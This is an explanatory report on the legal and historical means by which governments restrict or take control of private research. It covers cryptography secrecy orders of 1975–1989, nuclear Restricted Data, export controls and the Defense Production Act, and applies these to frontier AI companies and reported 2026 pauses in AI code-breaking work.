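# Whether states will suppress or absorb private AI research: evidence from cryptography, nuclear secrecy and current policy

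## What it means for a state to suppress or absorb research

When a government decides that a field of civilian research affects national security, it can restrict the research or its publication, take charge of it, or leave it alone. The United States has done each of these at different times with cryptography, the science of secret codes, and with nuclear physics. It now faces the same choice over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which private companies build.

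The problem usually starts when a private laboratory finds something that its government thinks dangerous to publish. In December 2026, for example, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, consulted it about what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings and kept their methods unpublished. Reuters, citing unnamed sources in a story published by The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, reported that both companies and Google had paused such work at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking service. In their statement, the companies mention no legal order.

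Suppression means that a state stops or restricts private research, or its publication, without taking the work over. Absorption means that a state takes control of private research through contracts, security clearances, privileged access or ownership, so that the work continues but the state decides its direction and who sees it. Voluntary restraint means that researchers or companies hold back work on their own initiative or at a government's request, without a legal order. The companies' actions in 2026 are closest to voluntary restraint. Liberalisation is the later loosening or removal of restrictions.

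Real cases tend to mix these:

- The US law that lets the government silence an inventor also provides for paying the inventor if the government uses the invention, which is suppression with a little absorption attached.
- The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, as FAS's *Security Classification of Information* recounts, put all of atomic energy under a government commission and kept rigid controls on information about it, which is both at once.
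- In the 1990s the US government tried to control the use and export of many advanced encryption programs and failed, so that suppression ended in liberalisation.
- While AI companies were holding back code-breaking work in 2026, the NSA was weighing rules that would require clearances for it, and voluntary restraint of that sort could turn into absorption.

### From a request to ownership

A government can leave private research alone or intervene to varying degrees. From lightest to heaviest, the interventions are informal requests, prepublication review, export licensing, secrecy orders, contract research by people with security clearances, and state ownership of the laboratory.

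In an informal request, an official asks a researcher or company to delay or withhold research, or to consult the government about it. The request has no legal force, but the government may buy from the company and could regulate it, so compliance is sometimes not fully voluntary.

Under prepublication review, researchers submit a manuscript to a government body before they publish it. Some do so voluntarily, others because a contract or a clearance requires it. It matters a great deal whether the reviewer can forbid publication or only suggest cuts. The NSA is reportedly interested in a similar arrangement, a first look at significant AI code-breaking findings, but it would see them before anyone has written a manuscript.

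Export licensing (or export control) requires a licence for sending listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* uses the term "deemed export" for sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national in the United States. The rule does not cover permanent residents or naturalised citizens. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* explains that it can apply even when no equipment crosses a border. A company could therefore need a licence to explain a controlled method to one of its own foreign engineers.

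A secrecy order forbids a patent applicant to disclose an invention. Under the statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, the patent office issues an order when a defence agency concludes that publication would harm national security. In peacetime an order lasts up to a year, and the agency can have it renewed. Most orders cover work that the government paid for, so the secrecy "amounts to the government silencing itself," according to the Federation of American Scientists. The exceptions, called John Doe orders, cover inventions in which the government has no property interest. A private AI company could receive a John Doe order, but only if it applied for a patent.

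Nestor (2026) argues in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that secrecy orders on private inventors may be unconstitutional prior restraints, which are government bans on speech before it is published. US courts presume such bans unconstitutional. But inventors rarely challenge secrecy orders in court, and even more rarely on constitutional grounds, so the argument remains largely untested.

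Nuclear information falls under a harsher rule that needs no patent application. Restricted Data is the US legal category for information on the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of their nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. Such information can be secret from its creation, whoever produced it, so lawyers call it "born secret". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) presumes that new information fitting the definition is classified until an official rules on it. If a private person produced the information without a government contract, the Secretary of Energy or the deputy must make that ruling in writing.

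In cleared research under contract, the government pays for the work, sets its aims, and admits only people who have passed a security investigation. Private firms ordinarily do secret work for the state this way. Governing research that the state did not commission in this way would be much more unusual, since, as Reuters notes, governments have rarely used clearance requirements to restrict theoretical science.

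State ownership goes furthest. The government owns the laboratory, the materials or the results, and often all three. The 1946 Act did roughly this for American atomic energy when it moved the whole enterprise from the Army to a five-member civilian commission.

Writers on AI often call the heavy end of this range nationalisation. R Street's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes and partnerships. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word can hide as much as it explains. One good reason, given in a comment from the authors' side under the essay *Soft Nationalization*, is that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it. A government could hold shares in an AI company and have no say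 in what it publishes. It could also own nothing and still decide nearly everything about one line of research, through clearances and a right to see results first. Absorption covers this second case, which talk of nationalisation tends to miss.

(The ordering is rough. A physicist with a clearance, a salary and colleagues to talk to may well feel freer than an inventor under a secrecy order, who has none of these, though the state reaches much further into the physicist's work.)

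### Safety research and capabilities research

In AI, the kind of research a restriction affects matters a good deal. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research is work on making them behave as intended, measuring their dangers and limiting harm. Many projects clearly belong to one category. For example, a study of whether a model conceals its mistakes from its users is safety research and would be of little use to a code-breaker.

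Single results are harder to sort. Researchers might test whether an unreleased model can find flaws in a widely used encryption method, and they cannot know beforehand whether it will. If it finds none, they have learned something about how dangerous the model is without producing an attack. If it finds a real flaw, they have learned this too, but they also have an attack and a fair idea of how to get more attacks from the next model.

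Anthropic and OpenAI give two safety reasons for running such tests: to learn what a model can do before releasing it, and to find weaknesses early enough for defenders to act. A government that orders a halt to AI code-breaking research also halts these tests unless it writes an exception for them, and then somebody has to decide who qualifies. The government also needs the test results itself. Under Executive Order 14409, a "covered frontier model" is one that US agencies judge to pass a classified threshold of cyber capability, and it is hard to see how they could judge that without somebody having the model attempt dangerous tasks.

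### Keys and chain reactions

Cryptography and nuclear physics supply most of the precedents, and a little of the science helps in seeing what officials were afraid of.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, which is a number, can read it. The scrambling procedure is usually public, so secrecy depends on the key, and an attacker with no better method can try every key. A key of *n* binary digits, or bits, has 2ⁿ possible values, which is about a trillion for 40 bits and about 72,000 trillion for 56. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. A government that wants to keep reading other people's messages therefore has a reason to care how long the keys are in the encryption its citizens may export.

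In older encryption methods, the sender and receiver share one secret key. They must first exchange it safely, for instance by courier, which is feasible for an embassy but not for two strangers doing business. Public-key methods remove this difficulty by giving each user a public key, which they publish, and a private key, which they keep secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.

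RSA, the best-known public-key method, builds a public and a private key from two prime numbers. With the primes 3 and 11, for example, the user multiplies them and publishes the product, 33, along with a second number, 3. The private key is 7, because 7 times the published 3 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. To send the message "4", the sender cubes it to get 64, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33, and gets the remainder 4. An eavesdropper who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can calculate the private key too. Factoring 33 is easy, but in real use the product has hundreds of digits, and the method is safe only as long as nobody can factor it in a practical time.

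Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in encryption methods, such as mathematical shortcuts that are faster than trying every key. Such a shortcut has always existed, as Anthropic and OpenAI say of the weaknesses they found, and discovering it changes only who knows about it. The remedy is to switch to a method based on different mathematics, which takes time. The two companies are hurrying and expect to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. The case for secrecy is strongest between the discovery of a weakness and the end of the switch.

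Fission is the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron strikes a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus can break into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that go on to cause another. Below 1 the reaction dies out, at 1 it runs steadily, as in a power reactor, and above 1 it grows. If *k* were 2, the eightieth generation alone would split about 10²⁴ nuclei, nearly half a kilogram of uranium, and in a bomb eighty generations take about a millionth of a second. Counting the neutrons released per fission looks like a routine laboratory measurement, but the result was also evidence on whether anyone could build such a bomb.

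Knowing this does not give anyone a bomb. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Most of the rest is uranium-238, which does not sustain the reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to a few per cent for most power reactors and to around 90 per cent for weapons. The two kinds are chemically almost identical and differ in mass by little more than one per cent, so separating them takes large industrial plant. (Reactors also turn uranium-238 into plutonium, a second bomb material, but that too takes plant.)

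This is probably the scientific difference that matters most for the precedents. A state can guard enrichment plants and account for uranium even after the physics has leaked, but a paper describing a cryptographic shortcut may give an attacker most of what they need. Frontier AI seems to lie between the two, because its methods can spread as text but using them at full strength takes a great deal of computing power. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

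### Will states intervene, how, and for how long?

"Will the government take over AI research?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether states will intervene at all. The answer depends on what counts as intervention, and a forecast that does not specify this can hardly be proved wrong. If an informal request counts, the United States has already intervened in one area of AI research. If only a binding order on privately funded research counts, the 2026 requests do not settle the question.

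For safety research, the form a state's intervention takes may matter more than whether the state intervenes. A secrecy order would leave researchers employed but unable to publish. A contract requiring security clearance would let some of them continue with better access than before, but exclude colleagues who could not get a clearance or did not want one. An export rule might hardly affect a laboratory whose staff were all citizens, but badly disrupt one that employed non-citizens.

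Restrictions also differ in how long they last. Some expire unless renewed, such as secrecy orders, which an agency can keep renewing each year. Restricted Data stays restricted until an official removes it from the category. Events outside the state's control can also end secrecy, especially when someone else makes the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding similar things. If that is right, a restriction on research gives defenders time, and its value depends on how they use that time.

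Each of the five kinds of evidence on these questions has limits. Laws define a government's powers but are weak evidence of how it will use them. Case histories show how officials and researchers behaved, but there are few of them, and the best documented are those that ended in public. Counts of secrecy orders cover many more cases but leave out papers that nobody wrote and requests that nobody recorded. The criteria behind the orders are also secret, so Nestor has to assume that today's classified procedures resemble the declassified ones. Current conduct towards AI companies is the most relevant evidence but the least settled, since much of it rests on unnamed sources who do not always agree. Reuters' sources, for example, say that all three companies paused their cryptography work, while VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all did. Published forecasts and models address the future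 directly, but they depend on their authors' judgement about a situation with no close precedent.

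## What existing laws allow governments to do

No American statute gives the government a general power to halt private AI research. Officials who wanted to halt it would have to use laws that Congress wrote for patents, atomic weapons, arms sales, wartime shortages and sanctions. Each law covers only some kinds of work, often depending on details that have little to do with how dangerous the work is, such as whether someone applied for a patent or whether an engineer holds a green card.

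### From a patent filing to a secrecy order

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when an inventor files a patent application. If the Commissioner for Patents thinks that publishing a private invention "might" harm national security, the patent office shows the application to the defence agencies, which include the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. If one of them concludes that publication "would" do harm, the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* requires the Commissioner to issue a secrecy order.

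*Secrecy Orders*, a chapter of the US patent office's manual, describes three types of order. Type I covers technology with military or space uses and lets the applicant file in 18 allied countries. Type II covers classified or classifiable material whose owner already has a security agreement with the Pentagon, and the owner handles it like other classified material. Type III covers everything else and forbids disclosure without the Commissioner's written consent, though it often comes with a permit that relaxes this. An AI company with no Pentagon security agreement would probably get Type III.

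A secrecy order restricts disclosure of the invention in any form, including conference papers and blog posts. Unless the order permits it, the company may not tell even its own employees about the invention if they did not already know. If the company has already explained the invention to a US citizen in the United States, it must warn that person about the order. If it has explained the invention to a foreign national, it must not mention the order to that person and must report their identity to the patent office. In a laboratory with international staff, managers could have to hide an order from colleagues who know the work well.

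Orders normally have to be renewed every year. However, an order in force during a war lasts without renewal until a year after hostilities end, and one in force during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends.

An applicant who objects to a secrecy order must first petition the patent office. According to USPTO's *Secrecy and License to Export* (2026), the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision, so the agency that wanted secrecy rules on the objection. After a refusal, the applicant has sixty days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The criteria for orders are secret, as the Federation of American Scientists notes, so the applicant can hardly argue that an invention falls outside them.

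An applicant whose invention is under a secrecy order can claim compensation only from the date when the patent office would otherwise have been ready to grant the patent. The applicant claims it from the agency that caused the order, for the damage from secrecy, the government's use of the invention, or both. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and under the U.S. Code the applicant can sue for the rest. Wilful disclosure carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to two years in prison, or both, and the inventor can lose the invention and every claim for compensation.

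A company can avoid these controls by keeping its method as a trade secret, but not by going straight to a foreign patent office, because an invention made in the United States needs a licence for foreign filing until six months after the American application. If an invention was made abroad, the USPTO does not show it to defence agencies.

### Secrecy without a patent

The Atomic Energy Act restricts a category of nuclear information called Restricted Data, whether or not anyone has filed for a patent. Disclosing it carries up to ten years in prison if the person had reason to believe the disclosure would injure the United States, and up to life if the person intended that injury. The government can also ask a court to forbid publication, as it did against the magazine *The Progressive* in 1979, and the publisher can then contest the ban in court. Because the category is defined by subject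 matter, a report containing a workable warhead design could fall within it even if a language model wrote the design, but a better way of training language models would not, however dangerous officials thought it.

Ordinary classification covers far more subjects, but only information that is "owned by, produced by or for", or under the control of, the US government. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets authorised officials classify such information if it falls within listed fields, including cryptology and science related to national security, and they can identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do. The order excludes basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. People with authorised access can challenge a classification within the agency and then before an interagency panel. Under the order, offenders can lose their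 clearance or face other sanctions, while prison sentences come from the espionage laws.

The classification order does not cover a company that pays for its own research and uses no government information. If the company signs a contract to produce results for an agency, the order covers at least part of its work. A President could rewrite the order without Congress, but an attempt to classify privately funded work would face the constitutional presumption against prior restraint.

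### Export rules and the protection of open research

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which civilian and dual-use technologies need an export licence, and other departments review the applications. It can impose a licence requirement by publishing a rule or by writing to a single company about particular exports, as it did with the chip maker Nvidia in 2022. Criminal violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. A company can appeal within the department, but Congress exempted these decisions from most ordinary court review. Constitutional challenges remain possible, like those Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger brought over encryption code in the 1990s.

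Under the deemed-export rule, the need for a licence depends on the method and the foreign employee's country, so a company may need one to share a method with a Chinese engineer but not with a Canadian engineer in the same office.

Two exclusions exempt most academic science from the rules. The first covers unclassified technology that its owner has published without restriction, although encryption software has special rules. The second covers technology arising from "fundamental research", meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided that the researchers intend to publish and have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Companies can also do fundamental research, but if a company decides to keep a result secret, that result becomes subject to the rules and needs a licence if it is on the control list.

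A company could need a licence to explain a controlled method to a foreign colleague, even though it could lawfully post the same method on the internet. A laboratory that voluntarily agrees to an official's request to withhold a result loses the fundamental research exclusion for that result, and may then have to deny its foreign staff access to it.

National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985, is the main policy statement in favour of openness. Under it, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should use classification where national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories. In principle, this stops agencies from inventing vaguer categories of partly secret research. But the directive makes an exception for restrictions in statutes,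 and a later President can withdraw it. It also gives private AI companies little protection, because its central promise concerns research that the government paid for.

### Compelling a company to work for the state

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) is better suited to absorption than to suppression, because its main powers make companies supply things. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), Title I lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and give them priority when the President considers this necessary or appropriate for national defence. To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must also find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship.

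*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, a legal analysis by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), distinguishes two powers in Title I of the Act. Priority orders put the government first in line for something a company already sells, and agencies use them regularly, including for software. Under the other power, the President can force companies to accept contracts and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities", which on its face might include computing power. The government has barely used the allocation part since the Korean War.

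Rozenshtein analysed the DPA after the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The strength of the government's case depends mainly on whether it wants an existing product or a new one. If it wanted the same model without the contractual limits, it could argue that only the terms of sale had changed, and Anthropic could answer that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government here. A version of Claude retrained to remove its safety restrictions looks much more like a new product. Commerce Department regulations generally let companies refuse orders for things they do not supply, and courts have become suspicious of agencies that claim vast powers under ambiguous statutes. Government lawyers could reply that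 the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Forced retraining might also compel a company to express values it rejects, which raises unsettled free-speech questions.

Nobody has tested either demand. An expert quoted by Courthouse News in February 2026 said that no government had used the DPA to make a company produce something it considered unsafe, or to dictate its terms of service. A company that wilfully disobeyed a Title I order would risk a fine of up to $10,000, and the individuals responsible would risk up to a year in prison. Rozenshtein writes that a company given such an order would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a restraining order, which can take only days.

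Title VII of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the government gather information. President Biden used it in an order that required AI companies to report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The order is no longer in force, but the government still has the power to require such reports.

The DPA does not allow the government to seize an AI company. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress let the Act's power to requisition property expire in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. Outright nationalisation would therefore probably need a new law, unless the owners agreed to sell.

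Most of the DPA is temporary. Congress moved its expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026 in a stopgap spending act, which became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). A House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would extend the DPA for five years but limit Title I priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A few provisions never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). One of them allows voluntary agreements, in which companies coordinate at the government's request and get some protection from antitrust suits. If the rest of the DPA lapsed, the government would lose its power under the act to compel AI companies but keep a legal framework for asking them to act together.

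### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President declare an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad. The President can then block or regulate transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. For an AI company, these might include transactions with foreign investors, customers or users of its computing services. The Act does not cover a project with no foreign interest. A company whose transactions are restricted can apply for a licence or sue. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

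The International Emergency Economic Powers Act exempts "informational materials" such as publications, unless other export laws already control them, so it is poorly suited to stopping a paper's publication. The Supreme Court also narrowed the Act recently when it struck down the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. But emergency powers can stay in use for years. After the old export control statute lapsed in 2001, Presidents ran the whole civilian export system under emergency declarations until Congress replaced the statute in 2018.

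### One company, four items

Suppose an American AI company takes no government money and employs some engineers who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. It has the weights of its best model (the numbers that training produced), a secret training method, a paper on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and an internal report that the model has a dangerous capability. The company intends to publish only the paper.

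| Power | Model weights | Unpublished training method | Interpretability paper | Dangerous-capability report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention Secrecy Act | Only if a patent application discloses them | Yes, if the company applies for a patent | Only if it reveals an invention under an order | Only if it reveals an invention under an order |
| Restricted Data | Unclear, if the model can produce nuclear weapon designs | No | No | Yes, for any nuclear weapons data in it |
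| Classification order | No | No | No | Only parts that an agency commissioned or supplied |
| Export rules | Yes, if on the control list or named in a letter | Yes, on the same terms, including for foreign staff | No | Only controlled technical details |
| Defense Production Act | Access to the model, yes; the weights themselves, untested | Reporting, yes; compelled use, untested | No power to ban it | Yes, the government can demand to see it |
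| Emergency economic powers | Transfers involving foreigners, in a declared emergency | Transfers involving foreigners, in a declared emergency | No | Doubtful, because of the exemption for information |

A model's weights are the easiest item to restrict. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May, days before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule. Training methods are nearly as easy to restrict, and controlling them could disrupt a company more because engineers have to discuss a method to use it. The company would have to get licences for some of its foreign staff or move them to other work.

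The interpretability paper is the hardest for governments to control, but it stays unrestricted only while the company intends to publish it and has no contract that limits publication. If the same team began working on a secret government model, new papers could be subject to both classification and export rules.

The capability report is a different matter, because a government would usually want to read it before deciding whether anyone else should. The DPA gives it a way to demand the report but no way to silence the company afterwards. For silence it would need nuclear content, government information, or the company's agreement. (If the report included a working attack on a widely used encryption method, this gap would matter a great deal.)

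### Britain, China and the European Union

Britain's patent secrecy law resembles the American one. Under section 22 of the Patents Act 1977, the head of the patent office can forbid publication of a patent application if publishing it might harm national security or public safety. A minister must review the ban within nine months of filing and at least yearly after that. Anyone who breaks the ban can be imprisoned for up to two years. The minister decides whether to compensate the applicant, whereas American applicants have a right to compensation. The Export Control Act 2002 protects communication in the ordinary course of scientific research from export controls, unless restricting it is necessary. Britain has no general deemed-export rule, so our imaginary company could usually brief its foreign engineers more freely in London than in San Francisco.

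China's laws reach further into private work. Its state secrets law, revised in 2024, allows science and technology to be classified and binds companies and citizens as well as officials. Unlike the American rules, it does not clearly limit secrets to information that the government owns, produces or controls. The Export Control Law of 2020 covers technology that Chinese citizens or companies provide to foreigners, which can include foreigners inside China, and lets the government temporarily control items not yet on its lists. A draft list from 2026 would add AI technologies. A Chinese laboratory with all four items probably could not count on keeping any of them out of the state's reach.

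The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation controls exports and leaves patent secrecy to member states. National authorities license listed technology that leaves the EU, including by email, and set the penalties. They can also require licences for unlisted items with certain military uses. The technology controls exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Under these rules, the paper would not need a licence, and the method and weights would need one only if they left the EU and were either listed or covered by a clause on unlisted items.

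### Powers that governments hold but may not use

President Trump has claimed that existing laws, including the Defense Production Act (DPA), are enough to rein in dangerous AI, but experts warn that nobody has tested them on frontier models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). The administration has openly threatened to use the DPA this way only once, against Anthropic. According to Lawfare, it had apparently dropped the idea within days and turned to declaring the company a supply-chain risk.

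A legal power can have an effect even when nobody invokes it. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court, as saying that "the availability of potential authority" is sometimes enough leverage to get a result through consultation. When a company gives in to a request, no court hears an appeal. Nobody could have predicted the reported 2026 pauses in AI code-breaking research from the statutes alone.

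## Cryptography research under secrecy orders and voluntary review, 1975 to 1989

Until the mid-1970s, most Americans who did serious work on codes worked for the government or sold to it, so the NSA could control the subject mainly through its own staff and contractors. William Friedman, the leading American cryptologist of the period, made nine inventions between 1933 and 1944. Two were so secret that nobody filed for a patent, and four more were still under secrecy orders in 1980, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Congress paid Friedman $100,000 in 1956 because the government had stopped him from selling his work.

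In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption. They had never seen classified material on the subject, so they had no secrecy agreement to break. An internal NSA history records that the agency regarded their technique as classified all the same. (British government mathematicians had found public-key methods a few years earlier and kept them secret.)

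NSA officials worried that foreign governments might learn from cryptography research that their codes were weak, or adopt new ones that the agency could not break. They also worried that academics might stumble on principles that the United States used in its own code machines, which stay in service for decades. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), a case study for the National Academies, reports that some machines then in use dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the agency was designing new ones to last until 2030.

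### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University. He warned that the IEEE and speakers on cryptography could be prosecuted if they had no licence under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The State Department licenses arms exports under these regulations, which covered cryptographic devices and technical data about them. Meyer signed as an IEEE member and gave only a home address, but he worked for the NSA.

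The IEEE went ahead with the session on 10 October, which featured work by Hellman and two students, Steve Pohlig and Ralph Merkle, according to Stanford CIS. Stanford's lawyers had told one graduate student that the university would pay for a professor's legal defence but might not pay for a student's, according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984). The student's adviser gave the paper instead.

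The government took no action against anyone. A Senate committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. If so, one employee changed who spoke at an academic conference, because the rules were too vague for anyone to say confidently that he was wrong.

### Two secrecy orders

George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, invented an encryption device with a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF). The university's patent foundation applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, the foundation, Davida and a graduate student received a secrecy order that the NSA had requested.

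Davida later told a House subcommittee that he first learned of the order in a telephone call that several students waiting in his office overheard. A departmental secretary might already have sent his technical report to anyone who asked for it, but the order required him to name people who had received it. He worried that he would have to prove he was not the source of any leak.

The university's chancellor, Werner Baum, protested to the director of the NSF, and newspapers across the country covered the story. On 15 June Davida received a one-paragraph notice that the Patent Office had lifted the order. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, explained that a middle manager had requested it by mistake, since the material had already been published. In *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*, Bremer (1978), the foundation's patent counsel, wrote that the foundation had made no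 formal appeal and credited the university administration's efforts. Both explanations are probably right. The earlier publication gave the agency a good reason to withdraw the order, but it seems to have looked for one only after the protests.

Carl Nicolai's case is harder to explain as a mistake. Nicolai and his fellow inventors in Seattle had designed a cheap voice scrambler for telephone and radio users, without government support, and applied for a patent on 20 October 1977. They received a secrecy order at about the same time as Davida. Two NSA directorates had opposed classifying the device. According to an internal history quoted in Vumetric's *Newly Declassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, thought so many similar systems were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". Inman requested the order anyway. He told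 the journal *Science* that where there was uncertainty, "we should err on the side of national security".

(Inman also said that he had introduced senior review of such requests after the Davida publicity, and that Nicolai's application had gone through it. Since the two orders came at about the same time, it is hard to see how both statements can be true.)

Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of a plan to limit Americans' privacy, and the Patent Office lifted the secrecy order on 11 October 1978. A Defense Department summary, printed in the House Committee on Government Operations hearings *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981), gives no technical reason, and records only that the order ended "during a major media attack on the secrecy system". The inventors claimed $2.5 million in compensation, which the Army refused because the order had ended before the patent was ready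 to issue. The inventors received their patent in February 1980. Inman remarked that the dispute had been good for their marketing.

After these cases, the NSA required that a board of its most senior employees approve any request for a secrecy order. Inman said that if Davida had simply published in a journal, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order".

### The Justice Department's opinion

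Export law looked more useful to the agency because it could apply to researchers who never sought a patent. On 11 May 1978, while both secrecy orders were in force, John Harmon of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel sent the President's science adviser an opinion on the export rules (ITAR). He concluded that the rules were unconstitutional where they imposed a prior restraint on cryptographic ideas that private scientists and mathematicians had developed. The closest parallel he could find was the Atomic Energy Act, which nobody seemed to have challenged on free-speech grounds either.

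A federal appeals court considered the same export rules that year in a case about rocket and missile parts. It avoided the wider constitutional question by reading the rules to cover only technical data with a significant connection to specific items on the munitions list. In August the Office of Legal Counsel reaffirmed its opinion and wrote that the court's decision had not settled the matter for cryptographic ideas.

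The opinion did not bind the courts, and the Justice Department never published it. It became public only on 28 February 1980, when the House subcommittee put it in its hearing record. For nearly two years, researchers had worried about Meyer's warning without knowing that the government's own lawyers thought the rules unconstitutional.

Officials also kept using the same rules in other fields. Pierce notes that in August 1982 the Departments of State, Commerce and Defense forced the removal of more than a hundred unclassified papers from an optical engineering symposium in San Diego by threatening ITAR penalties, even though the legal argument for openness was much the same as in cryptography.

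### The dispute over Adleman's grant

The NSA also tried to gain influence over research grants. In 1975 an NSF grantee who also worked with the NSA told the foundation that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers could find no such law, and the NSA's legal office knew of none. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control of the field. Fred Weingarten of the NSF replied that the foundation had already checked. The officials dropped the point, though one remarked that they would have to get a law passed.

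Weingarten agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals but refused to accept secret objections, which he described as "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". Three weeks later, an NSA official wrote to thank the NSF for also agreeing to consider security implications. Weingarten's superior noted internally that he had not agreed to this.

In 1978 the NSF's director suggested that the NSA might prevent future trouble by sponsoring some unclassified university research, and Inman called the idea "most attractive". The first attempt went badly. On 14 August 1980 an NSF official phoned Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his latest proposal. The official called it an "interagency matter". Inman phoned Adleman the next day to say that the NSA wanted to pay for the work.

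Adleman refused. He said he had applied to the NSF, and he wondered what would happen if the NSA wanted to classify his results and he objected. Inman had also written to the NSF about Adleman and another RSA inventor, Ronald Rivest. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had decided that openly publishing the two men's probable results would seriously damage national security.

The NSF itself funded Adleman that December, on the new condition that he report any result that might need classification and delay publishing it for up to sixty days while officials decided. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Rivest worked, objected to the wording and negotiated a different version before accepting his grant in September 1981. The NSA started its own unclassified grants programme and made its first award in the 1982 fiscal year.

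This came closer to absorption than anything else the NSA tried in these years. It failed with Adleman largely because he had another source of money. A mathematician needs a salary and perhaps a few students, which the NSF could easily pay for. A researcher who depended on equipment that only the state could provide would have found it much harder to refuse.

### Inman's appeal and the study group

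By then Inman had been arguing the agency's case in public for almost two years. In October 1978 he gave *Science* the first press interview by an NSA director and asked for a "dialogue" with academics. He indicated that the agency would like powers similar to the government's powers over atomic energy research. In a speech in January 1979, he said he knew of no legal limits on publishing privately developed cryptographic information within the United States.

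The restrictions Inman proposed in that speech were fairly moderate. They would cover only a "central core" of critical information, the government would bear the burden of proof, a court would review each case, and anyone who lost money would receive compensation. But he said he could not describe the danger in more detail without revealing secrets, so his audience had to take the need for restrictions on trust.

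In response, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members first met on 31 March 1980. They included NSA general counsel Daniel Schwartz, two university administrators, a representative of the professors' association, and people from five mathematical, computing and engineering bodies, including Davida. Baum, who had been Davida's chancellor when the secrecy order arrived, chaired the group.

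Schwartz suggested that the group provisionally accept that public cryptography could sometimes endanger national security. In May the members voted 7 to 1 to consider a system of prior restraint, without deciding whether they wanted one. Cipher Deavours, a mathematician who attended as an observer, complained that few members knew any cryptology and that some had been consultants for the NSA. The House Committee on Government Operations also thought that the public members had not received all the facts they needed.

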